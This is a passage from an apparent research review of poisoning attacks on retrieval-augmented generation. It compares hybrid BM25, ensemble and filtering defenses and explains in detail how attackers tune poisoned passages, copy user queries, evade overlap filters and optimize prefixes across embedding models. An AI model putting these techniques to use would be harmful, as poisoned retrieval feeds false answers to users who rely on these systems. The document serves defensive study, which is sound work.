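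Other fluent attacks give this explanation some support. In *RefineRAG*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) generated false passages with a language model, then replaced individual words to raise their similarity under Contriever while keeping the question's keywords fixed. They measured overlap with the query on a scale from 0 to 1, using the longest sequence of words that appeared in both texts in the same order. On Natural Questions, their poisons scored 0.55 and gibberish poisons 0.36. This measure counts common words as much as rare ones, so it is only a rough guide to BM25 scores. Wang and colleagues also report that their poisons transferred to other retrievers. *ADMIT* (2025), which describes an attack on fact-checking systems, reports strong transfer to unseen retrievers for readable poisons that stay close in meaning to genuine evidence.

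The explanation also suggests which poisons BM25 might have removed. Each poison starts as a copy of the passage Contriever ranks first. When Contriever matches that passage to the query through synonyms, as in the earlier example of "bad guy" and "villain", the copy may share few words with the query and rank low under BM25. Hybrid search could then push down those poisons and leave the rest. But it would also push down the genuine passages they were copied from, so some of the protection might make good answers harder to find.

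Varying the starting passage would help test the explanation. Qian did this on Contriever, where a separate run of the normal attack had a hit rate at 10 of 85.2%. Starting from a random passage on the same topic lowered the rate by 6.3 points, and starting from a random passage in the collection lowered it by 22.1 points. The optimizer can therefore make up for much of the missing relevance on the model it targets. If poisons rank well under other rankers because of inherited relevance, those that start from unrelated passages should transfer much less and rank lower under BM25, but Qian reports neither result.

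### Adapting the poison to the defense

An attacker who knows about the defense can optimize the poison against it. Qian added a reranker score to the objective, computed with a cross-encoder from the same family as the defender's. For the system that also used BM25, Qian added a term rewarding word overlap between the poison and the query.

| Defense | Hit rate at 10, standard poison | Hit rate at 10, adapted poison | Time per adapted poison |
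|---|---|---|---|
| Dense with reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 42 minutes |
| Hybrid with reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% | 51 minutes |

Against hybrid search with a reranker, adapting the poison recovered only a quarter of the hit rate lost to the defense (4.3 of 17.3 points) and raised the share of manipulated answers from 41.5% to 44.1%. Against a reranker alone, it recovered just over half of the lost hit rate. Adaptation also increased the time per poison from 15 to 51 minutes.

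Qian attributes the smaller recovery to the difficulty of scoring well with the embedding model, BM25 and the reranker while staying within the fluency limit. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that adding rankers makes joint optimization harder, but part of the difficulty comes from the fluency limit, which the attacker can change. With dense search alone, raising the perplexity limit from 50 to 80 increased the hit rate at 10 from 84.6% to 87.9%, and lowering the limit to 30 reduced it to 76.3%. If the operator doesn't filter for improbable wording, the attacker has less reason to keep perplexity low.

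The attack may also be weaker than others that account for a reranker. Nie and colleagues built poisons that score well with both the retriever and the reranker and survive being split into chunks. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the poisons succeeded 92% of the time, but only 56% when the reranker was left out of the objective. That 36-point difference is much larger than the 4.4 points of manipulation that Qian's attack regained by adapting to a reranker. Nie and colleagues did not test systems with BM25, so their results don't show whether a keyword score would have made the poisons harder to tune.

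Qian reports no adaptive test against hybrid search alone. The keyword term appears only together with the reranker's score, so we can't tell how much of the 4.3-point recovery it produced. The central question about hybrid retrieval as a defense is whether an attacker can add the right words to regain the 5.4 points that BM25 removed, and a separate test would answer it. Such an attack would probably be faster, since it wouldn't have to run the reranker during optimization. The full adaptive attack added 36 minutes, and adapting to the reranker alone added 27. If the keyword term accounts for the other nine, adapting to hybrid search would take about 24 minutes per poison.

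An extra 36 minutes of computing is negligible for an attacker targeting one question, but it matters more when making thousands of poisons. Making all 3,452 one after another would take about 36 days with the standard attack and 122 days with the adapted one, though an attacker with several machines could work faster.

An attacker may do better to spend the time planting more poisons. When Qian planted three standard poisons per query, the hit rate at 10 on dense search rose to 94.3% and the share of manipulated answers to 69.2%. Making three standard poisons takes 45 minutes, less time than making one adapted to the full defense. Qian did not test this against hybrid search, but the gain of almost ten points on dense search is larger than the loss caused by BM25.

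### Comparisons, language models and scale

All of these results come from a single-author study by Qian, who also re-implemented the four attacks used for comparison. Some of those versions look weak. On MS MARCO, Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE attack reached the top ten for every known query on all nine models they tested, but Qian's version did so for 72.1%. A stricter fluency requirement may explain part of the gap. Qian's version of PoisonedRAG, which joins text meant for the retriever to a false claim, reached the top ten for 78.6% of Natural Questions queries. When Wang, Wang and Wang planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question in a collection seven times larger, the poisons took about 94% of the top five places.

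Weak versions of rival attacks would make SilentRetrieval look better, but they wouldn't affect the difference between dense and hybrid search, because Qian tested both with SilentRetrieval's poisons. It matters more that Qian tested none of the rival attacks against hybrid search. Without results for gibberish poisons in the same hybrid system, the study can't show that fluency or the choice of starting passage got SilentRetrieval's poisons past BM25.

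The figures for manipulated answers are less reliable than the hit rates. When Qian planted edited passages without any false claim, GPT-4 still judged the system to have endorsed the attacker's answer for 21.3% of queries. The rate was only 14.7% for the unedited passages with the claim added. Qian also reports 38.4% for the gibberish attack of Zhong and colleagues, which has no component for controlling the answer. Wang, Wang and Wang found 0% for the same attack using a strict match with the target answer. The 52.3% for hybrid search may therefore include answers that the poison did not cause.

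The four language models that received the passages are old: Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat. The share of manipulated answers ranged from 48.6% to 57.5%, depending on the model. Somewhat newer models do not seem to resist fluent poisons much better. When Nie and colleagues tested their own attack on a full system, it succeeded on 96% of Natural Questions queries with DeepSeek-R1 and 94% with Qwen3-Max, compared with 93% with Llama-2-7B. The choice of language model does not affect the hit rates, since retrieval happens first.

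Qian tested hybrid search only on the collection of 361,000 passages. With dense search, the hit rate at 10 fell to 74.2% in a sample of 1,500 queries when the collection grew to 21 million passages. More genuine passages would also compete with the poison in the BM25 list, so hybrid search might remove a larger share of these poisons from a collection of that size.

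## Poisons that repeat the words of the query

An attacker who knows the user's question can copy it into a poisoned passage, which can raise the passage's score in both halves of a hybrid retriever without any optimization.

### A question with a false answer attached

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) build each poison in *PoisonedRAG* from two parts. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the attacker's wrong answer, and they put a second piece of text in front of it to get it retrieved. In the black-box version, where the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, the second piece is the target question. They reason that no other text would resemble the question more closely.

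Zou and colleagues tested only embedding models, but the effect on BM25 can be calculated from its formula. In one of their examples, the question is who the CEO of OpenAI is, and the poison supports the answer "Tim Cook". With the question in front, the poison contains "OpenAI" three times and "CEO" twice. In a passage of average length, with $k_1 = 1.2$, those counts give 71% and 63% of the maximum BM25 score for each word. The question alone contains each word once, which would give 45%.

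Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets, planting five poisons per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The system used Contriever to retrieve five passages per question, so all five could be poisons. The table gives the share of retrieved passages that were poisons.

| Question set | False passage alone | Question in front | Text in front tuned to Contriever |
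|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 36% | 89% | 94% |

Copying the question made a large difference on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA the false passages worked on their own. Tuning with HotFlip took about 26 seconds per poison and added at most five points. When the system ranked by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, copying did better than tuning on both MS MARCO (93% to 76%) and Natural Questions (96% to 92%).

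The copied question contains nothing specific to Contriever, so the attack doesn't depend on transfer between embedding models. With ANCE and a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, the poisons made up at least 91% of the retrieved passages on all three question sets. *RIPRAG* (2025) compares copying with tuning on a surrogate when the real system has a more complex retrieval pipeline. In one such test on Natural Questions, copying produced the attacker's answer 29% of the time, and tuning on a surrogate did so 22% of the time.

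### Why the rest of the passage matters

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Embedding models gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the key sentence first, used the same spelling of a name as the query or repeated the name. Most of these biases favor a short poisoned passage that opens with the words of the query.

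Fayyaz and colleagues then had eight models choose between a document that named the subject three times but lacked the answer and one that contained the answer surrounded by eight unrelated sentences. No model preferred the document with the answer in more than 8% of 250 pairs. This is a harsh test, since few real passages surround an answer with so much unrelated text.

A single copy of the question is often not enough to get a passage retrieved if the rest of the passage is about something else. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, put queries at the start of random MS MARCO passages and ranked each passage against the whole collection. With one copy of the query, the passage reached the top five for at most 4.3% of queries on four embedding models and for 18.4% on a fifth. With three copies, it did so for 34% to 47%, depending on the model. Zou and colleagues' poisoned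 passages need only one copy, probably because their false text is also about the question. An attacker with an unrelated message, such as an advertisement, would have to include the question more than once, which makes the passage easier to spot.

A reranker may not remove these passages. Tamber and Lin tested four rerankers, and a random passage containing one copy of the query reached the top five for 9% to 37% of queries. The passage competed with only 100 passages from a BM25 search, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for the embedding models.

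Enough genuine passages that closely match a question can also crowd out poisons that copy it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the black-box attack after adding passages that contained the correct answer and were close to the question in meaning. Their F1 score for retrieval is 1 when the system retrieves all the poisons and nothing else. On Natural Questions, it fell from 0.96 to 0.48 with a medium-sized set of added passages and to 0.19 with a large one. An operator could write such passages for the most important questions, but not for unanticipated ones.

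### Fusing BM25 with latent semantic analysis

Unlike these studies, *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, by Sung, Zhou and colleagues, merges a keyword ranking with a semantic one. They used 300 scientific claims from SciFact and 323 queries from the medical collection NFCorpus. For each query, they planted one, three or five poisons that contained the query. In the main tests, an unrelated instruction followed the query, such as a request to translate or reverse some text.

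Their hybrid retriever merged the top 100 results each from BM25 and latent semantic analysis (LSA), using reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60. LSA is an older method that turns text into vectors without a neural network. It takes a table of how often each word occurs in each document and compresses it to a small number of dimensions, here 64. Words that tend to occur in the same documents get similar vectors, so a query about tumors can match a document about cancer.

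A document's vector in LSA is a weighted sum of its words' vectors, so a poison that consists only of the query points in the same direction as the query. No genuine document can match that direction better. Appending an instruction adds more words to the sum, which turns the vector away from the query's direction, especially when the query is short.

The table shows the hit rate at 10 with five poisons per query, each made of the query and an instruction. It also shows NDCG without poisons, which measures how well each retriever normally works. BGE-small is a neural embedding model with 33 million parameters that Sung and colleagues tested separately.

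| Retriever | Hit rate, SciFact | Hit rate, NFCorpus | Normal NDCG, SciFact | Normal NDCG, NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% | 0.662 | 0.308 |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% | 0.295 | 0.221 |
| Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 100% | 91.0% | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% | 0.713 | 0.345 |

Fusion didn't lower the hit rate on either collection. On NFCorpus, the hybrid retrieved a poison for 11 more queries than BM25 alone and 28 more than LSA alone. The increase is small, but the fusion formula can explain it. Reciprocal rank fusion favors passages that appear in both lists, which hurts a poison tuned to one embedding model but helps one that repeats the query. A poison ranked 12th in both lists scores 2/72, or 0.028, while a genuine passage ranked first in one list and absent from the other scores 0.016. A poison can therefore miss the top ten of both retrievers and still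 reach the merged top ten.

One poison was nearly as effective as five at reaching the top ten. With a single poison, the hybrid's hit rate was already 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus. The extra poisons mainly displaced genuine passages. On SciFact, the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the hybrid's top ten fell from 66.3% without poisons to 64.7% with one poison and 54.7% with five.

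Query length may explain why NFCorpus was harder to poison. A medical abstract about a two-word query can use both words many times and outscore a poison that contains each of them once. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a passage of average length, five occurrences of a word score 1.77 times as much as one. Few genuine abstracts contain every word of a long scientific claim, so few are likely to outscore a poison that copies the claim.

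The 87.6% for BM25 may also be too low for a live system. Sung and colleagues calculated BM25's vocabulary and word weights from the clean collection and kept them fixed. When they put the poisons for all the queries into one collection, the share of NFCorpus queries that retrieved one of their own poisons rose to 97.2%. With fixed scores, the extra documents could only have lowered a poison's rank, so the word statistics probably changed between the two tests. A live search engine updates these statistics as documents arrive, so a query word that appears in no genuine document would raise the poison's score instead of being left out of the calculation, as it is with a fixed vocabulary.

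### How far the hybrid result carries over

The semantic half of this hybrid is LSA, which is weak and isn't a neural embedding model. Adding it to BM25 lowered normal NDCG on SciFact from 0.662 to 0.465, so an operator who measured search quality would not use this combination. LSA also works from word counts, like BM25, so its ranking of a passage that copies the query might match BM25's more often than a neural model's would.

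The BGE-small results suggest that a neural model would not have helped on SciFact. Poisons that contained only the query had a hit rate of 100% on both collections. On SciFact they cut NDCG to 38% of its normal value for BGE-small and 39% for BM25. A relevant document that drops from first place to sixth keeps 36% of its value in NDCG, so these figures are consistent with five poisons at the top of nearly every list. If five poisons hold the first five places in both lists, reciprocal rank fusion must also rank them first, because each scores at least 2/65 and no genuine document can score more than 2/66. Sung and colleagues did not test this combination.

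The size of the collections probably matters more. SciFact has 5,183 documents and NFCorpus has 3,633. In Tamber and Lin's tests on 8.8 million passages, a larger BGE model ranked an off-topic passage with one copy of the query in the top five for only 1.6% of queries. They planted one passage instead of five and counted the top five instead of the top ten, so collection size isn't the only cause of the gap. Hit rates near 100% for poisons with unrelated instructions may not hold in a large collection, but Zou and colleagues got high rates in collections of that size using poisons with on-topic text.

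Sung and colleagues did not generate answers, so their hit rates don't show how often a poison would have misled the user. Attacks with the same retrieval score can differ considerably in how often they change the answer. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues reported that the language model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and got 62%, although the F1 score for retrieval was 0.96 in both studies. Adding genuine passages to the model's input reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

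Even with these limits, query copying narrows the claim that hybrid retrieval keeps poisons out. Thornton reported that combining BM25 with vector search blocked every gradient-tuned pair, but an attacker who knows the query may do better by copying it than by tuning for one embedding model.

### Knowing only some of the words

An attacker will often know the subject of a question but not its exact wording. Sung and colleagues simulated this by giving each poison two or four words drawn at random from the query. They excluded from the draw common words such as "the", words shorter than three letters and words that did not appear in the clean collection. The table shows how much of the query the drawn words covered and the hybrid's hit rate at 10 with five poisons.

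| Queries | Average usable words | Two words: share of query | Two words: hit rate | Four words: share of query | Four words: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.33 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 with eight or more usable words | 10.63 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.48 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

In NFCorpus, 57.6% of queries have no more than two usable words and 90.7% have no more than four, so a poison that repeats two or four words usually covers the entire query. These poisons therefore mostly test an attacker who knows the full query, even though the NFCorpus row seems to show that two words are enough to poison most queries.

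The long SciFact queries are a better test of partial knowledge. Repeating two of a query's roughly eleven words gave a hit rate of 39.5%, and repeating four gave 89.5%. The words were chosen at random, so a real attacker might do better by choosing distinctive ones. Sung and colleagues also tested the collection's rarest words, but treat the result as an upper limit because finding those words requires the collection's statistics. An outsider can still guess that a surname or protein name will be rare.

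Matching two query words would probably help a poison less in a larger collection, where more genuine documents would also contain both. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of documents, independently of the others. A collection the size of SciFact would then have about 0.5 genuine documents with both words, while one of 8.8 million would have 880. With four such words, the expected number is below one even in the larger collection. Related words tend to occur together, so the true numbers would be higher, but each additional word the attacker guesses correctly still rules out most of the competing documents.

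### Rejecting passages that repeat the query

Since these poisons repeat the query, an operator could reject any passage that contains too much of it. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that computes the share of the query's words that a passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects the passage if that share reaches a threshold. The system checks its 50 candidates in order until ten have passed.

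| Threshold | Words in the poison | Hit rate, SciFact | Hit rate, NFCorpus | NDCG without poisons, SciFact | NDCG without poisons, NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Full query | 100% | 91.0% | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| 0.95 | Full query | 0% | 0% | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| 0.95 | Four random words | 78.0% | 22.3% | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| 0.40 | Four random words | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.082 | 0.065 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every poison that copied the full query, but this was guaranteed because such a poison contains all the query's words. An attacker who knows about the filter can leave out one word. If a query has ten equally rare words, a poison with nine of them has an overlap of 0.90 and passes. It loses only a tenth of its BM25 score, and the four-word results show that far less overlap often suffices.

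The same threshold halved NDCG on NFCorpus, even with no poisons in the collection. Any genuine document that contains both words of a two-word query has full overlap, so the filter rejects many of the best matches. On SciFact the loss was small because few genuine documents contain all the words of a long claim. However, an attacker can also leave out a word most easily when the query is long. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 stopped most of the four-word poisons but ruined ordinary search on both collections.

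The filter also undermines BM25 by discarding the passages that BM25 is designed to rank highly. The best result may well be a forum thread or help page with the user's question as its title, and a rule based on word overlap can't distinguish that page from a poisoned passage.

Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a reranking method that avoids returning several similar passages. The hit rates stayed at 100% and 91.0%. The method picks the most relevant candidate first and penalizes only later candidates that resemble it, so it can remove duplicate poisons but still keep the first one.

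Training a classifier to recognize inserted queries may wrongly flag fewer genuine passages than an overlap rule does. Tamber and Lin trained one that missed 0.3% of passages with inserted queries on SciFact and 2.2% on NFCorpus, and wrongly flagged 1.0% and 1.3% of genuine passages. But a second classifier missed 11.6% on SciFact, even though it differed only in the unrelated sentences used for another part of its training. Both learned from queries inserted into random passages or scrambled words. Tamber and Lin did not test a question followed by a fluent false answer, where the question is less obviously out of place.

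### When an attacker can predict the user's words

Most published attacks, including 10 of the 13 compared by Zhang and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows the query. This is reasonable for questions that many people ask in the same form and for queries that software generates from a fixed template, but less so for a long question that someone types once. Short queries are the easiest to guess in full, although the NFCorpus results suggest that poisons aimed at them also face the most competition from genuine documents.

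A poison can still be retrieved when the attacker guesses the query's wording only partly right. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each target question five times and searched with the new wording. With Contriever, the poisons' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, and stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. The share would probably fall further with BM25, which doesn't match synonyms, but BM25 would still match "OpenAI", which nearly any question about the company's leadership has to include.

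Operators can make the wording less predictable by having a language model rewrite queries before the search, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing left the success rate of the black-box attack on Natural Questions unchanged at 62%. They also found that attacks were less effective in conversations, where the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns, and they attributed this to the rewriting.

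In a large collection, a poisoned passage that copies one query is also rarely retrieved for others. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, their black-box poisons appeared in the results for only 0.3% of them.

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can copy a document that already answers their questions. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which a language model writes a false version of a genuine document but keeps as many of its words as possible, because paraphrasing would lower its rank in keyword search. Tamber and Lin tested a simpler version on embedding models by adding a random sentence to the end of the passage that each model ranked first. The altered passage reached the top five for 54% to 84% of queries. They did not test BM25, but the added sentence removes no matching words, so it would lower the BM25 score only by making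 the passage longer.

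## Optimizing one passage against several embedding models

An ensemble of embedding models has no simple public formula like BM25's, so the attacker has to find one text whose vector is close to the query's in several separately trained models. It is unclear how much harder each added model makes the search, or whether the attacker needs to search against all the models jointly.

### Raising the average or the lowest similarity

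Zhong and colleagues looked for the passage with the highest average similarity to a group of queries under one model. Against $n$ models, the attacker can instead add up the similarities of a passage $a$ to a query $q$ under all of them:

$$\max_{a}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_i(q,a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the attacker gives to model $i$. The attacker can also maximize the passage's worst result:

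$$\max_{a}\;\min_{i}\;\bigl[\mathrm{sim}_i(q,a)-\tau_i\bigr]$$

The threshold $\tau_i$ is the similarity a passage needs to reach the top k under model $i$. Subtracting it makes scores comparable across models, because a similarity of 0.7 may be very high for one model and ordinary for another.

Maximizing the sum of a passage's similarities and maximizing the minimum can favor different passages. Suppose a passage needs a similarity of 0.70 to enter the top k under each of two models. A passage with similarities of 0.95 and 0.55 has an average of 0.75 but enters the top k for only one model. A passage with 0.72 under both has a lower average but enters both. The sum therefore suits an attack on a system that adds up scores, and the minimum suits an attack on a rule that requires the models to agree. If the system uses a union rule, the attacker needs neither objective and can target the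 weakest model.

An outside attacker usually can't see the thresholds, which depend on how well the genuine passages match the query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of the fifth-ranked genuine passage to the query under GTE-ModernBERT. It averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, where all the attacks succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. Each added model makes it more likely that at least one threshold will be high.

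### What access the attacker needs

A joint attack needs a similarity score from every model in the ensemble, but not every model's weights. In *TROPT*, which presents a software framework for attacks that optimize text, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) poisoned MS MARCO with ten passages aimed at questions about Harry Potter. They tuned the passages on 61 queries and tested them on 62 others. They used gradients for the open model E5-base-v2, but OpenAI's API returns only vectors for text-embedding-3-small, so for that model they tried random changes and kept those that helped. A poisoned passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test queries.

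These were two separate attacks, one per model, each with its own optimizer, poisons and index. The result shows that each model is vulnerable on its own, but not that one passage can rank highly under both.

Chang and colleagues also retrieved passages using only vectors. For each query, they planted one passage made up of a fixed instruction to the language model and a short prefix optimized to get the passage retrieved. They sampled thousands of prefixes, scored them, and gradually favored the tokens in the best ones. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the planted passage reached the top five for 100% of queries on seven models and 90% on the eighth, text-embedding-3-small. The other seven were GTE-ModernBERT, Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, three sizes of Qwen3, and commercial models from Voyage AI and Alibaba.

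Chang and colleagues attacked each model separately. With GTE-ModernBERT, a prefix of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect results on seven of the 11 collections they tried. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded for more than 80% of queries. Without a prefix, the instruction never ranked in the top five. Chang and colleagues say they did not test hybrid search or reranking.

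### What makes a joint search harder

When two models use different tokenizers, the attacker can't simply add their gradients together. The attacker can instead compare whole texts by their measured similarity, which works with any model that returns a vector. Losing the gradients may not weaken the attack much. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods for bypassing chat models' safety training, a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. The 14 methods ranked similarly when used against embedding models, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

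A change that helps under one model can also hurt under another. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, had a related problem tuning passages both to be retrieved and to make a language model produce the attacker's text. With a single combined objective, the training loss fluctuated and both success rates stayed low. They then gave each goal its own part of the passage. Two embedding models should conflict less than those two goals, since both models reward closeness to the same query.

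Tuning one part of a passage to each of two embedding models would weaken both parts, because each model embeds the whole passage. *SentAttack* (2026), which describes an attack on dense retrievers, assumes that the vector of two joined texts is roughly the average of their separate vectors, weighted by length. Suppose each half of a passage has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the query under the model it was tuned to, and 0.3 under the other. If the halves' vectors have a similarity of 0.3 with each other, the joined passage scores 0.74 under both models. That would pass the average threshold that Chang and colleagues measured on NFCorpus but fall just short of the MS MARCO threshold of 0.75.

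Every model also has to score every candidate, so the cost grows with the size of the ensemble, but it stays low. Chang and colleagues embedded up to 150,000 texts per query, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. Using all three would cost $1.18. On one data-center graphics processor, the search took 1.6 minutes for Contriever, 2.3 for GTE-ModernBERT and 7.6 for the smallest Qwen3 model, or about 12 minutes for all three. A joint search might need more candidates to find a good passage, but an attacker could afford to score many times this number.

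### Prefixes that work on other models

The models in an ensemble are all trained to match queries with relevant text, so words that an attacker tunes to score highly on one model may also score highly on the others. Chang and colleagues tested this by using the prefixes they had tuned to each model, unchanged, on the other seven. For five of the eight models, the table gives the share of FiQA queries for which the poisoned passage reached the top five results.

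| Prefix tuned to | GTE-ModernBERT | Contriever | Qwen3-8B | Voyage AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernBERT | 100% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Contriever | 40% | 100% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Voyage AI | 60% | 40% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 90% |

The average over all 56 pairs of different models is 61%, close to the 65% that Qian found for fluent poisons and far above the rates below 1% for HotFlip gibberish. Chang and colleagues count the three Qwen3 models and Alibaba's model as one family, and the rates within this family are 80% to 100%. Without those pairs, the average is still 53%.

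All the figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on ten queries. Individual figures are therefore uncertain: six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. The paper's text attributes the 10% on OpenAI's model to the smallest Qwen3 model, but its chart attributes it to the largest. The overall pattern doesn't depend on any one of these figures.

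The attacker's goal probably explains most of the gap between these prefixes and HotFlip gibberish, since each prefix targets one known query and can use words related to that query's subject. The most common token in the FiQA prefixes, for example, was "business". When Chang and colleagues scattered a prefix's tokens at random through the passage, the attack still worked for 68% to 91% of queries on six of the eight models. OpenAI's model was the clearest exception, at 6%, and prefixes tuned to other models rarely worked on it.

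Including the query in the passage also helps the attacker. In five tasks with an email assistant, adding the query to a tuned prefix raised the passage's average similarity by 0.03 to 0.07. An attacker could therefore start with the query's words, which increase similarity under every model, and use the joint search only to gain whatever similarity is still needed.

Gradient-based poisons also sometimes transfer to models they were not tuned to. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found that transfer of GASLITE poisons was often limited, especially for those aimed at a wide range of queries, but did occur between related models, including Contriever and its further trained version. Zhong and colleagues had found almost no transfer between those two models with HotFlip, a weaker method. Pairing a model with a further trained copy of itself is therefore riskier than the HotFlip results suggested.

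### Estimating the effect on a fused system

We searched for published attacks on fused embedding models, with poisoned passages tuned either to one member or to all of them, and found none. The results for single models still put some limits on the possible outcomes of such a test.

Suppose a system merges the results of two embedding models with reciprocal rank fusion and returns ten passages. A poisoned passage that ranks fifth or better in both lists scores at least 2/65. At most eight genuine passages can score higher, so the poisoned passage always reaches the merged top ten.

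Poisoned passages tuned to OpenAI's model alone reached that model's top five for 90% of queries and the smallest Qwen3 model's top five for 100%. If both figures come from the same queries, the passages reached both top fives for 90% of them, and fusing the two models would have kept out very few. This overlap is at least 50% for OpenAI's and Voyage AI's models, and between 10% and 20% for OpenAI's model and Contriever. Fusing OpenAI's model with Contriever would therefore have offered much more protection, though a poisoned passage can also reach the merged top ten without being in both top fives.

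An attacker who tunes a passage for both models should do at least as well as one who tunes for a single model, because the single-model passage is still an option. The closest published evidence on how much joint tuning adds comes from a test of rewritten queries. Paraphrasing the query lowered the success of the attack by Chang and colleagues by less than ten points on most collections, and tuning one prefix to several paraphrases at once fully restored it. Joint tuning optimizes the same kind of sum, but over several models instead of several queries. Tuning to paraphrases is easier because their vectors are similar within a model.

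Poisons for broad sets of questions rarely transfer between models, so the attacker would have to tune them against all the models at once. If the fusion rule requires a high rank from every model, the attack can't succeed more often than the best attack on the most resistant model alone. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, 50 HotFlip poisons reached BGE-M3's top 20 for about 6% of MS MARCO queries. A joint HotFlip attack on BGE-M3 and Contriever should therefore reach both top 20 lists for no more than about 6% of queries, even though Contriever returned the poisons tuned to it alone for 89%. A better optimizer would raise this limit, and HotFlip came last in the TROPT comparison on chat models.

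A second model's value to an operator depends on its own resistance to attack and on how differently it ranks poisoned passages tuned to the first model. Adding a third model from the same family as the other two may increase the compute needed for each search without keeping out many more poisoned passages.

### Earlier attacks on combined image classifiers

Researchers had already studied attacks on several image classifiers at once. A small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that images tuned to make one network output a particular wrong label almost never made another network output that label. Images tuned against several networks together worked much more often on a network left out of the tuning.

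In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues examined in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defenses can be combined into a strong one. They found that an attacker who took the whole combination into account could still fool it with small changes to the image.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) applies the joint approach to embedding models that place images and other media in a shared space. Its objective is the weighted sum above, with a weight of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ surrogate models, and the attack optimizes against a different model in each round.

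This history is a reason for caution about combined defenses, but it doesn't show how often a joint attack on text would succeed. Images give an attacker two advantages that text doesn't: a pixel can be changed by a tiny amount, and every classifier receives the same pixels, so the gradients are easy to add. On images, tuning against several surrogates helped against a model the attacker had never used. That finding probably matters most for retrieval, because an operator may hope to keep one model hidden.

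### Keeping the second model secret

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that relies on a hidden model. The defense filters passages after retrieval rather than merging rankings, but it raises the same question about secrecy as a hidden second retriever would.

The filter runs an encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each retrieved passage. The difference between the two vectors shows how the passage shifts the encoder's internal state. The filter keeps only the dimensions that respond most, shortens unusually long shifts, and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median of the adjusted shifts, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The filter treats passages as suspicious if their shifts point away from the median and from their nearest neighbors, and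 it passes at most half of the retrieved passages, rounded up, to the language model.

With one poisoned passage among ten and Mistral-7B as the language model, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. It can also discard useful passages. With Llama-3.1-8B and no attack, the filter lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 76% to 61%.

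Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every poison if four conditions hold. Poisons must make up fewer than half of the retrieved passages, the genuine passages must produce similar shifts, and every poison's shift must point far enough away from every genuine one. The resulting gap in scores must also be wide enough for the filter's cutoff to fall inside it.

The requirement on genuine passages is very strict. Because the filter subtracts the average, the remaining shifts add up to zero. With one poison among ten passages, the average of the nine genuine shifts is therefore one ninth as long as the poison's shift. The theorem requires that average to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two genuine shifts, so no two can differ by more than about an eleventh of the length of the poison's shift. Real search results, some only loosely related to the question,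 will rarely be that uniform.

The experiments also show that the attack can succeed even when most of the passages are genuine. Averaged over the three question sets, its success rate rose from 6% when one of ten passages was poisoned to 36% when four were. The paper's worked examples also don't match its printed formula. They list distances as high as 3.96, but the formula takes a weighted average of cosine distances, which can't exceed 2.

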